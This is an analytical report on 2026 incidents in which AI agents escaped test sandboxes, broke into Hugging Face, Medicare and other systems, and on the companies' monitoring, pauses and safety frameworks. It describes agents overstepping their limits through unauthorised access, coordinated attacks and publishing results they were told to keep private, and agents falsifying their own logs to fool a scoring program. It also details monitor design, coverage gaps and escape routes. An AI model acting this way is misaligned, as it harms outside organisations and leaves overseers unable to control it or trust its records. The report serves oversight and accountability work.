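The harm was modest given the agents' access. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. But the agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and OpenAI had to rebuild a research cluster because of them. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

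Isolation failed first, and the shared credentials made that failure worse. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company's ordinary security tools worked on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the response failed both times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better detection would not have helped on 27 June, because staff had correctly identified the activity and let it continue.

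### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

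About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under six days, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. A safety test that runs one agent at a time would not reveal this behaviour.

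METR's account of the motive differs slightly from OpenAI's, which describes agents searching for solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused.

The most important finding for monitoring is that agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale and seems to have been aimed at the scoring program, not at human investigators. Even so, a company that reconstructs an incident from its agents' logs needs a second record that the agents can't alter.

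The investigation's independence is open to dispute. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

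Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the researchers had to answer seven set questions about a short period, could not run the main model, and analysed the transcripts with another OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. One reply agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their data proved inadequate. Another commenter said no other industry would call such a report independent.

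The scope of METR's investigation is a bigger problem for an assessor than the redactions. METR had the raw transcripts, so its account of what the agents did is well supported. But METR did not investigate the earlier events in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or the company's response, so nearly everything known about who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

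The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Whether OpenAI broke its April 2025 framework depends on how that model should have been rated, because the framework required the main safeguards during development only for Critical models. For High models, it still called for security controls during development. If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI should already have reduced the risk sufficiently but plainly had not.

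Within days of the disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that outside experts thought the models might have crossed into the Critical category. OpenAI first used that rating on 1 September, for Astra. Its technical report strengthens the experts' case. It says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" and find unknown flaws in the process, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical.

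A breach of the framework is likely but unproven, because the definition requires success against many well-protected systems and the agents seriously compromised only two companies. A weaker objection is that the definition describes what a model can do, while the break-in took hundreds of agents working together, but anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run hundreds. The breach of OpenAI's own procedures is much clearer, because agents that should have been isolated from the internet and from one another were isolated from neither.

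### Other escapes

Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. It had reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

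Breaches affected three organisations in 141,000 runs. That is a very low rate, but the risk also depends on the number of runs, and a company that tests this much can expect even rare failures to happen. The breaches did not necessarily violate Anthropic's framework, which at most required the company to report them if they contradicted the sandboxing described in a Risk Report.

Containment also failed in contractor-run tests involving models from Meta and Google. Part of the protection that failed was an arrangement between companies. A framework that covers only the developer's own systems does not specify how contractors should isolate the model or how soon they must report an escape.

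Some incidents happened outside hacking tests. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal and opened public and private files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian authorities said the agent did not reach any individual's personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that used exposed passwords, got past paywalls or reached internal parts of websites.

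Employees saw similar behaviour in ordinary internal use. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused access to a long-running internal model after failures that its earlier tests had not caught. It published this the day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model had instructions to keep some benchmark results private, but got onto the internet and posted them publicly.

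| Incident | What failed | Who noticed | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, May to July | Isolation, shared credentials, escalation | OpenAI staff, in May and June | About six weeks from the first internet access to the shutdown of the service | Outage; administrator-level takeover |
| Hugging Face, July | Isolation, credentials, monitoring | Hugging Face | Nine days from the first break-in until OpenAI made the connection | Code run on 41 machines; private data and code taken |
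| Anthropic's tests, from April | Test configuration | Anthropic, in a review | Up to about three months before disclosure | Three organisations breached |
| Medicare portal, June | Limits on an agent with web access | OpenAI, in a review | 54 days to find, 30 more to notify | Private files opened |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Network filtering, automatic stop | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes to alert, about two and a half hours to stop | Contact with an outside chatbot |

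These are the cases that someone found and made public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more, across all the major AI companies. A company with a long list of disclosed incidents may be looking harder than its rivals, so before comparing totals, an assessor should ask how many runs each company reviewed.

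### Offensive tests and ordinary work

OpenAI's main reply is that the July test was unlike normal use. To measure its models' full ability, the company had told them to attack software and had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The models also lacked the standing instructions that customers' versions receive. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. According to OpenAI, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company calls these experiments preliminary.

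A hundredfold reduction is large, and it is good evidence that the July rate overstates the danger to an ordinary customer. It is less reassuring for a company that runs agents in huge numbers. If one unprotected agent in 20 attacked something outside its task, a hundredfold cut would leave one in 2,000, or 50 cases in every 100,000 runs. (The one in 20 is only for illustration.)

The tests were also part of the problem. Some readers of METR's report argued that developers should retire ExploitGym because so many of its tasks are impossible that it practically trains agents to cheat. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. That should help, but real work may also contain impossible tasks.

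Offensive goals can't explain every incident. The message board began with a missing file, and the agent in the Medicare portal was looking for spending figures. In one AISI study, 10 of the 122 runs in which agents had internet access included actions that nobody had sanctioned. That is 8%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The rate can't be applied to all agents, but the study shows that unsanctioned actions are common enough to appear in a small sample.

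AISI's other study ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It measured how often agents completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. No one had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the agents' task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the classifiers were off, both figures are a poor guide to what customers would see, but the more than fourfold increase between the models is more useful. Since the rate counts only completed attacks, Astra may have been more willing to attack or just better at finishing. The distinction hardly matters for containment, because a more skilful agent needs stronger containment even if it is no more willing to attack.

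OpenAI's reply also partly counts against it, because switching the safeguards off called for stronger isolation and closer monitoring than usual. Companies have to run their models without safeguards to find out what they can do, and their frameworks depend on the results. Each new model will therefore go through a period in which isolation is almost the only protection. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such tests should run on machines with no internet connection. OpenAI had good reasons to switch the safeguards off, but it monitored these tests less than its everyday coding work.

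### What OpenAI has promised since

In August, OpenAI said that its monitors would page security staff about the most severe problems at any hour. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI's wording leaves the decision with people, although the company said it was also working towards automatic shutdown. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* made the rule sound automatic by reporting that the flagged process would be "immediately halted" if the alert was not shown to be false in time.

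A real case tested the rule within a month. On 20 September, an agent in training that was trying to identify the author of a blog post got through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began looking at it three minutes after that. But the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic stop had failed.

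Under the August rule, the run should have stopped no later than about 45 minutes after the escape, but it continued for more than an hour and a half beyond that. The staff may still have followed the rule as written, because it covers only the most severe alerts and this one may have had a lower rating. OpenAI found that its monitors had underrated the severity of some escapes of this kind. Either way, the agent stayed in an environment that OpenAI knew was not secure.

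OpenAI's later review found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route. In some cases, the system had classed an agent as contained because it failed to get the information it requested, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. Mediafax reports that the company then added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to stop this kind of escape. The company also paused its most advanced training and resumed it on 1 October.

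OpenAI's clearest new promise is that its frontier models will have no live internet access during training. According to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*, the ban lasts until stronger safeguards are in place, and OpenAI decides when that is. The promise to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order came in November, after the slow stop in September.

| Promise | What supports it | What is still needed |
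|---|---|---|
| No live internet during training | Two independent blocks; OpenAI's own break-out tests | Results from testers OpenAI doesn't control; conditions for ending the ban |
| Alert within 30 minutes | 15 minutes in September; about 30 in a replay of July | The number of escapes that raised no alert, or too weak a one |
| Pause unless staff can clear a severe alert in 30 minutes | The September run went on for about two and a half hours | Response times for every severe alert since |
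| Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | OpenAI's statement | Timed drills on live runs |

OpenAI's monitoring has grown considerably. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes four layers. Detectors that use little compute first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and actions of anything they flag. At the third layer, an investigating agent can go through the agent's whole history. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend entirely on logs that an agent might falsify.

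OpenAI isn't sure that the first layer can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the detectors did not flag. If the detectors completely miss a new kind of misbehaviour that shows up in 100 separate pieces of activity, there is a 99% chance that at least one reaches the second layer. The chance falls to 14% if it shows up in only three. The design is therefore much better suited to catching another swarm than a single agent that misbehaves briefly. In both cases, the second layer still has to recognise the misbehaviour it receives.

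OpenAI's monitoring may also have a gap in coverage. In August, OpenAI said it required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By the end of October, it guaranteed complete coverage only for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, with "most workloads" covered for those above an older model, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Unless the exceptions are all outside training and testing, OpenAI has narrowed its August promise. An assessor should ask whether they are, because the model behind the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and could fall between the two October thresholds.

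### The replay of July

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent check of this result.

The replay rules out one worrying possibility, that the new system would miss even an attack OpenAI already understands. But while investigating the incident, the company had tuned its monitoring specifically to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred there, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would detect a different attack.

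Recorded agents also can't react to a monitor. The July agents worked hard to figure out how the scoring program would judge them. Future agents may do the same with monitors, especially as models become better at recognising tests.

A replay also doesn't test how people respond to an alert. It shows when an alert would have gone out, and OpenAI infers that someone would then have stopped the agents. In June, people had the alert and let the run continue. In September, they began reviewing an alert within minutes, but the run still went on for hours. The failure was that training continued during the investigation, though Business Today presented the September alert as a success because the team could investigate before training ended. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors raise on a normal day, which affects how seriously tired staff take the next alarm.

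The September escape, though embarrassing, is better evidence because it was real, OpenAI had not planned for it, and the monitors caught it in 15 minutes. The escapes that the monitors underrated are evidence against the system. Mediafax gives no number for those, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share of the escapes the system caught properly.

One success in a replay and one in real life are far too few to establish a detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that its monitors catch at least nine escapes in ten, OpenAI would have to catch 29 new escapes in a row, because a system that catches exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. OpenAI can't wait for 29 real escapes, so most of them would have to be staged by people who did not build the monitors and do not tell the builders what to expect.

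## Comparing the speed of security upgrades with the speed of the agents

Even a protection that works well can arrive too late. To judge whether a protection arrived in time, an assessor needs to know when the model gained a dangerous ability and when the matching protection started working. Companies usually publish neither date, but they do announce when they think a model has reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold. Those announcements allow a rough comparison.

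### Thresholds and the dates of their protections

| Threshold | Declared | State of the protections | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with weapons (ASL-3) | May 2025, as a precaution | Switched on at the release of Claude Opus 4 | Protection, since Anthropic had not confirmed the crossing |
| Google DeepMind: help with biological weapons | 2025, as a precaution | Strengthened in 2025 | Unclear without exact dates |
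| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | February 2026, as a precaution | Due by the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex that month | Same time, if OpenAI followed its rule |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | 1 September 2026, after evidence in August | Some work still on hold in mid-August, awaiting stricter security | Ability, for the work on hold |
| Anthropic: doubled pace of AI progress | 10 November 2026 | Some finished by October 2026, more due in January 2027 | Threshold, for the unfinished parts |

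Anthropic did best in May 2025. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* reported that the company switched on the stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a model past the threshold to go into use once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the company had reassessed it, so the protection was on time by Anthropic's own rule. The release date doesn't show how well Anthropic guarded the model when staff used it before release. The new protections also didn't reach every system, as the gap in filtering contractors' traffic showed.

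Google DeepMind's security upgrades are hard to compare with the speed of its agents because its framework only recommends security levels, so reaching a threshold sets no deadline for securing the weights. An assessor would have to ask the company when it judged that each threshold had been reached and how well it was protecting the weights on that day.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability as a precaution. The launch date shows when the main safeguards were due, but not when OpenAI needed to have the security controls that its framework calls for during development.

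OpenAI went from High to Critical in 208 days. In early August it disclosed that it was pausing some work because of Astra's cyber abilities. On 18 August, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal. For that work, the model's abilities arrived before the security they required, and OpenAI responded by pausing the work. That is a good use of a conditional promise, but a pause does less against theft, since a thief can still copy the weights of a model that nobody is running.

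### What Anthropic declared in November

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing that the company had activated part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's own statement is in an investor filing, which Zinner compares with two earlier versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened at least once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which it had met by 10 November.

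The plans in Anthropic's policy for this threshold are mostly continuing projects, so they have no single start date. The word "activated" suggests something more like what happened in May 2025, when the company switched on a defined set of protections. In November the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement two days later. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, had promised on 5 November to publish a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

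The threshold means two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. It doesn't mean that Anthropic has a system that improves itself without people, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) notes that there is no evidence of such a system.

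People who have seen much of the evidence disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's November study then put the growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who concluded from her METR colleagues' findings that the threshold "has already been crossed". A calculation of lag could therefore start on 15 July or on 10 November, 118 days later.

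### How far agents advance in the meantime

Over an interval t, with a doubling time d, the time horizon grows by a factor of

g = 2^(t/d)

If the doubling time d is four months, the horizon doubles four times, growing 16-fold, in the 16 months from OpenAI's April 2025 framework to its announced rewrite. The table shows how much this growth depends on d.

| Interval | Length | d = 3 months | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
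|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | 6 weeks | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's move from High to Critical | 208 days | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's framework to its announced rewrite | 16 months | 40 | 16 | 4.9 |
| The SL5 Task Force's plan | 3 years | 4,096 | 512 | 35 |

The choice hardly matters over six weeks, but over 16 months it changes the answer by a factor of eight. Over three years, the formula provides little more than a reason to start early.

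Measured horizons help narrow the choice of doubling time. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Starting from 40 minutes, a doubling time of four months (d = 4) gives 2 hours 15 minutes after those seven months, almost exactly METR's original figure for GPT-5. A doubling time of three months would give about 3 hours 20 minutes, and one of seven months would give 1 hour 20 minutes. The match at d = 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of around four months come partly from the same models.

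A harder test is to predict the figure for GPT-6 Astra from that for GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. The formula gives about 45 hours at d = 3, 21 hours at d = 4 and eight hours at d = 7. METR's estimate for Astra is about a working week, or 40 hours, so progress was faster than a four-month doubling time predicts. Some of the difference may come from METR's changes to its tasks, since d = 4 gives 28 hours when starting from the three hours Lee lists for GPT-5. Four months still seems a sensible central value for this period, and seven months is clearly too slow.

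The formula also assumes that the doubling time, d, stays the same. If the growth of horizons at Anthropic had sped up as much as the growth of its benchmark scores, a four-month doubling time would have become about two months, and the six-week delay would allow 1.6-fold growth instead of 1.3. METR measured those scores on an index of many benchmarks, so the conversion is only a guess. But the index included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and a company has to protect such models before outsiders can chart them.

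### Anthropic's Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a better record of how quickly one company completes security work, because it sets target dates for its goals. The table combines the October edition (Anthropic, 2026) with the earlier goals archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The table includes two goals on misuse that Anthropic expected to help it prepare for automated research.

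| Goal | First target in the record | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Inventory and cost analysis for a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then mostly met |
| Prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Automated search for jailbreaks, better than outside bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
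| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of critical AI development, analyzed by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data centres and platform security added |

Anthropic graded these results itself. It has mostly met its dates, but several of the goals it finished were to choose, plan or prototype something. The prototype for checking outputs did lead to a working control. Anthropic now signs all the text its models generate internally, and this has already exposed one harmless fault.

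The delayed environment is the clearest example of a missed deadline. In April, Anthropic gave itself 43 days to list the components and analyze their costs and timelines. The work took 181 days because Anthropic moved the staff to the broader hardening work in May. That move was probably better for security in the short term. When Anthropic declared the goal broadly achieved, it had built test environments and begun using some controls, but had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

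Work on the jailbreak goal shows that better AI speeds up defence too. Anthropic compared its automated attacker with the best human submissions to its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while people took weeks or months. Defenders are therefore also getting faster as the agents' time horizon doubles every four months, although finding a weakness quickly is only useful if someone can also fix it quickly.

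Anthropic dropped two other kinds of goal. After finishing a study of how long to keep customers' data, it decided not to set a new goal with a deadline. In October, 18 days after the deadline, it retired a goal on checking that its models follow their published principles. It had done much of that work, but had tested its arguments about the models' alignment less extensively than intended.

On 19 October, Anthropic wrote in the Roadmap that AI might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and that it expected to have finished most of its listed goals by then. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the plan as having serious steps against theft and monitoring of all internal AI development in place by the time the company reaches its threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met 22 days after publishing that forecast,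 and 52 days before the monitoring was due.

Anthropic can reply that it counted the threshold as met because it expects to reach it, so the dangerous models are still to come. Mathur reports that Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, about when the monitoring should be ready. This reply is reasonable for the next model but weaker for the three unreleased models already in use, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

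### Why revision dates mislead

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and its second 16 months later, and announced a rewrite 16 months after that. Anthropic has revised its policy far more often, going from version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July.

By this measure Anthropic is much faster than OpenAI. But Anthropic's versions all left the minimum for weapons-related models at the protections of May 2025, while OpenAI has tightened its controls considerably without changing the text of its framework. So the 16-fold growth between OpenAI's framework and its announced rewrite does not measure how far OpenAI's security fell behind.

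An old threshold isn't necessarily out of date either. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, but companies write thresholds before models reach them. An old framework becomes a problem if the protections it requires no longer stop current attackers, or if the company hasn't turned them into working controls.

Revising a threshold can change the date on which a model crosses it. The Anthropic Risk Report from August has separate sections on updates to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A model with the same abilities might cross a threshold under one version but not under the next. Crossing dates are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

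The growth formula has a similar weakness. Danger also depends on an agent's permissions and on what it does without being asked, so a horizon 16 times as long doesn't make an agent 16 times as dangerous. For hacking, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would be a better choice, and it gives 11-fold growth over the 16 months.

### A fairer measure of lag

A fair measure would count the days when a particular model lacked a protection it needed. The count should start with the earliest credible evidence of the dangerous ability or behaviour, even if the company recognised it only later. It should stop when someone has checked that the protection works on every system involved, or when the company removes the exposure some other way. Days when nobody runs the model don't count for containment, but they do count for theft as long as a copy of the weights exists.

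OpenAI's July break-in shows that even a short lag can be harmful when an agent is already past the danger point. The containment lag was 17 days, from the renewed escape on 8 July to the full halt on 25 July. Counted from 26 June, when agents in the same test first took over the package service, it was 29 days, less any time the tests were stopped. At d = 4, the horizon grows by only about 10% in 17 days, but in that time the agents broke into Hugging Face.

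The same method gives a range of delays for Anthropic's central monitoring. If Anthropic finishes it on 1 January 2027, it will be 52 days late counting from the company's declaration, or 170 days from METR's plausible date in July. Partial monitoring already exists, so these are upper limits for each starting date. An assessor with inside access could replace them with the dates when each important system came under monitoring.

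It would also help to divide the lag into the time a company took to recognise the danger, decide on a response, and install the protection. OpenAI had evidence about Astra in early August and made its designation on 1 September, so it spent at least three weeks deciding how to classify the model. Better engineering would not have shortened that stage. After the September escape, OpenAI resumed its most advanced training within 11 days. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic made within about a month of its July disclosure. Companies can evidently change some controls within days or weeks once they decide to.

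Protections that take years to build, such as those of SL5, need a different test. If a protection takes L months to build and the horizon doubles every d months, work has to begin while the horizon is still 2^(L/d) times shorter than the dangerous length. Suppose agents become dangerous enough to need SL5 at a horizon of one working week, and SL5 takes three years to build. With a doubling time of four months, work would have to start at a horizon of less than five minutes. That is roughly where GPT-4 was in March 2023, when few boards would have approved such a programme.

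A fairer test is whether a company began building a protection as soon as it forecast that the protection might be needed within the time it would take to build. In the May edition of its Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) already thought dramatic acceleration plausible by early 2027, while doubting that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. On those estimates, the protection would not be ready for the models that might need it. By October, Anthropic was planning to run models in isolated environments soon, and by the end of November it had built its highly restricted clusters. If those clusters provide the isolation that seemed infeasible in May, the company underestimated how quickly it could build, and an assessor should be more skeptical of the next estimate of one to two years.

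## What companies do when security is not ready

When a model's security is not ready, a company can delay training, restrict its own staff's use of the model, hold back a release, or change the commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI did all four between them in 2026. A delay alone is weak evidence that a framework binds the company, because managers delay products for many reasons. An assessor also needs to know whether the framework required the decision, whether an incident forced it or management chose it, and who could have overruled it.

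### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

One episode gives an idea of how Anthropic's original policy worked in practice. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that safety staff warned Dario Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

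If the tests had shown the opposite, the policy would have required stronger protections. If Anthropic couldn't put those in place at once, it had to use a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. This rule reflected Anthropic's broader pledge, summarized in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate protections before its models reached the next level.

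Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A news brief by AI Coachella Valley (2026) reports that the company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also reports that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The board could have stopped the change, but nobody outside the company could, because the policy is one of what Anthropic calls its "voluntary commitments".

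Firstpost's headline, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, describes the change accurately. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it no longer breaks a promise if it doesn't.

### The argument over the change

According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would fall behind while less careful companies continued, and the world might be no safer. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition.

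This argument holds only if rivals are willing to carry on when Anthropic stops, and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces total risk by more than its own models add. The second condition is much harder to establish. Without it, the argument would justify any level of danger as long as some competitor was worse.

Critics of the change argue that other people had relied on the promise. Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence makes this argument hard to dismiss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Other companies then become more interested in the practice. Anyone who chose Anthropic because of its pledge to pause based a career decision on a promise the company later withdrew.

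The objection is weaker for lawmakers. Supporters of voluntary policies hoped that common industry practices would become the minimum standard in regulation, and a practice can be a model for a law even if companies are free to abandon it. But lawmakers who held off on regulating because companies seemed to have bound themselves have a fair complaint.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work several times between July and October. The August dates come from its *Path to Astra* and press reports from that time.

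| Date | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | All training and use of the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack | No restart reported |
| August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deployment of its latest models | After two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |

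The Hugging Face attack forced the July halt. The case that OpenAI's framework required a pause is strongest for August, because OpenAI then had evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development. But the attack had happened only weeks earlier, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework alone would have stopped the work.

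At a staff meeting in September, Altman also discussed coordinating a wider, voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui reports that OpenAI also paused new subscriptions to the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, for reasons unrelated to safety. Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI wanted to protect service for existing customers. The shortage may have made the later training pause easier for OpenAI, since some machines that aren't training models can serve customers.

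OpenAI paused training on 20 September after an agent escaped during training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition does not specify any safeguard, test or outside approval, so OpenAI could resume on its own judgment.

OpenAI did substantial security work before it resumed frontier training. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. Agents used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the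 error in their source code in February but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions, monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that take real skill to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Agents had just escaped in these tests, so OpenAI still relied on the monitors and the order to stop.

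OpenAI announced the restart of training on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. So the company decided when to pause, what counted as a repair and when to restart, and outsiders could examine the restart only afterwards.

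OpenAI's 11-day pause delayed progress only slightly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 6% in 11 days. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a long one, though the company did stop valuable work without knowing how long the repairs would take.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns.

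Customers pay for persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first error is of little use. But a persistent agent may also look for a way around a password or a blocked website. The company therefore gave up a commercially attractive improvement, at least for a time, and nobody has reported that an attack by this particular model forced the decision.

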